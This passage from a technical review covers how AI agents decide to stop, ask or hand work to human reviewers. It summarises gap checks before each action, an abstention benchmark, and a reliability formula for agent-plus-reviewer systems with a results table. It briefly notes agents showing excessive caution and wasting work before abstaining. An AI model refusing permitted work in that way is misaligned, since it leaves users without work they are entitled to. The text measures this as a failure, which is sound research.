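Some reasons to stop have little to do with confidence. An agent may be certain that a payment is correct and still lack permission to make it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, therefore propose checking the requirements of each operation before the agent carries it out. They distinguish three kinds of gap:

- In a specification gap, required information is missing. If a user says "give Sarah a bonus", the agent should ask which Sarah, how much and why.
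- In a verification gap, the agent can't confirm something it relies on, such as whether its last action worked. It should make one limited check, then continue or hand over.
- In an authority gap, the next action creates a commitment that nobody has approved. The agent should explain the consequences and ask for approval.

In a preliminary test of 144 scenarios with seven model families, these checks blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. The agents remained usable in 75% to 92% of scenarios where they had authorisation. A designer can adjust the checks to trade safety against usability, much as one would adjust a reject threshold. But raising a confidence threshold is a poor substitute for a permission check, because it also stops many actions that the user has approved.

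A third group, Luo, Wen and Wang, published a related benchmark, *Agentic Abstention*, in 2026. According to Liu and colleagues, it adapts tests of online shopping and command-line work, along with questions from AbstentionBench, so that some tasks become impossible. It measures whether agents stop and how quickly. An agent that gives up after 40 useless searches has made the right decision, but it has done much more unnecessary work than one that stops after two.

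Most of these problems don't occur in Liu and colleagues' informational tasks or in a question-and-answer test, where declining only means giving no answer. The three approaches complement each other because pairs reveal excessive caution, timing reveals wasted work, and a check before each action can prevent the harm that the other two only record.

### Scoring the reviewer as well as the agent

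None of the benchmarks above measures what happens after a handover. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, evaluate the agent and its human reviewers as one system. If the agent handles a share c of cases alone and is right on a share a of those, and reviewers are right on a share h of the rest, then the system's reliability is

c × a + (1 − c) × h.

More review can make a system less reliable. In the running example with h = 0.90, if the classifier labels groups A, B and C and the reviewers label the rest, the reliability is 0.6 × 0.93 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 91.8%. Sending group C to the reviewers as well raises it to 92.8%, but sending them everything lowers it to 90%, because the classifier is more accurate than they are on groups A and B.

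The researchers tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In a typical case, the agent had to search a patient's records and decide whether a kidney injury had developed within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gave a verdict and a confidence score, and the system accepted the verdict if the score was above a threshold and otherwise sent the case for review. The researchers used half the cases to find the threshold that met a target with the least review, then tested the same threshold on the other half. An agent qualified if the 95% lower bound on the system's reliability was at least 76%.

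The table shows six of the systems. Accuracy and ranking quality are from the first half of the cases, and the other figures are from the second half. The last column shows the lowest reviewer accuracy at which the system would still qualify.

| Agent | Accuracy alone | Ranking quality | Sent to review | Reliability | Reviewer accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 67.7% |
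| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 0.645 | 41.6% | 79.6% | 89.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 61.9% | 87.4% | 75.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.676 | 33.9% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | 76.2% | Cannot qualify |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs about a third more review because its stated confidence is worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Qwen is as accurate as MiniMax and its confidence separates verdicts better, yet it sends nearly twice as many to review. Agents often state the same few confidence levels, so a small change in the threshold can send a large batch of cases to reviewers. Qwen's nearest usable threshold gives far more reliability than the target requires.

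GLM-5.2's estimated reliability was just above the target, but its lower bound was only 72.5%. The researchers had already aimed 5 percentage points above the target when choosing thresholds, to reduce such failures. Across a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds chosen with this margin qualified, compared with 46% without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified only by sending every case to review.

No clinician reviewed these cases for the experiment. The researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, and this assumption contributes 26.6 of Sonnet 5's 85.6 percentage points. It also treats all cases as equally difficult for reviewers. If the cases that confuse the agent also confuse clinicians, the true reliability will be lower. GPT-5.6-Luna would not qualify if reviewers were right 88% of the time.

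In this experiment, review also came only after the agent had finished. That suits a written audit, which does no harm until somebody relies on it. The framework allows approvals and corrections during a task, but the researchers haven't tested them.

### Measures that carried over from single decisions

Ranking quality could be measured in much the same way for single actions in ReDAct and finished audits in READY. Across READY's 16 systems, it had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.12), so an accuracy leaderboard is a poor guide to which agents can recognize their own errors. The area under the risk–coverage curve could also be applied to the audits, but it kept its main weakness as a measure of ranking. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.80, so it mostly reflected how often the agents were right.

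The curve is easy to draw only when review comes at the end of a task, because researchers can then run each agent once, save the results and calculate what would have happened at every threshold. A handover during a task changes the later steps, so each threshold needs its own runs or a simulation of them.

Coverage measured as a share of steps is hard to compare between agents that take different numbers of steps, so ReDAct counts handovers per task, and READY reports the share of finished cases that people review. The success rate of the whole system replaced selective risk, because handed-over cases still need a right answer. For agents that must stop on their own, paired scores and a record of actions replaced accuracy, since the final reply alone isn't enough to tell whether an agent really abstained.

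None of these experiments includes total cost, which Chow's rule minimises, in its main results. ReDAct reports the cost of computation but assigns no cost to a failed task, and READY sets a reliability target instead of a cost for errors. The failure cost that would justify a handover can still be calculated from ReDAct's figures. On the 400 ALFWorld tasks, running Qwen3-80B alone cost $9.22. Adding GPT-5.2 with the perplexity threshold cost $16.25 and avoided about 50 failures, or 14 cents per failure avoided. Random handover cost $14.15 and avoided about 35, also at 14 cents each. The perplexity threshold therefore has the lowest total cost of the three if a failed task costs more than 14 cents; below that, running Qwen3-80B alone does.
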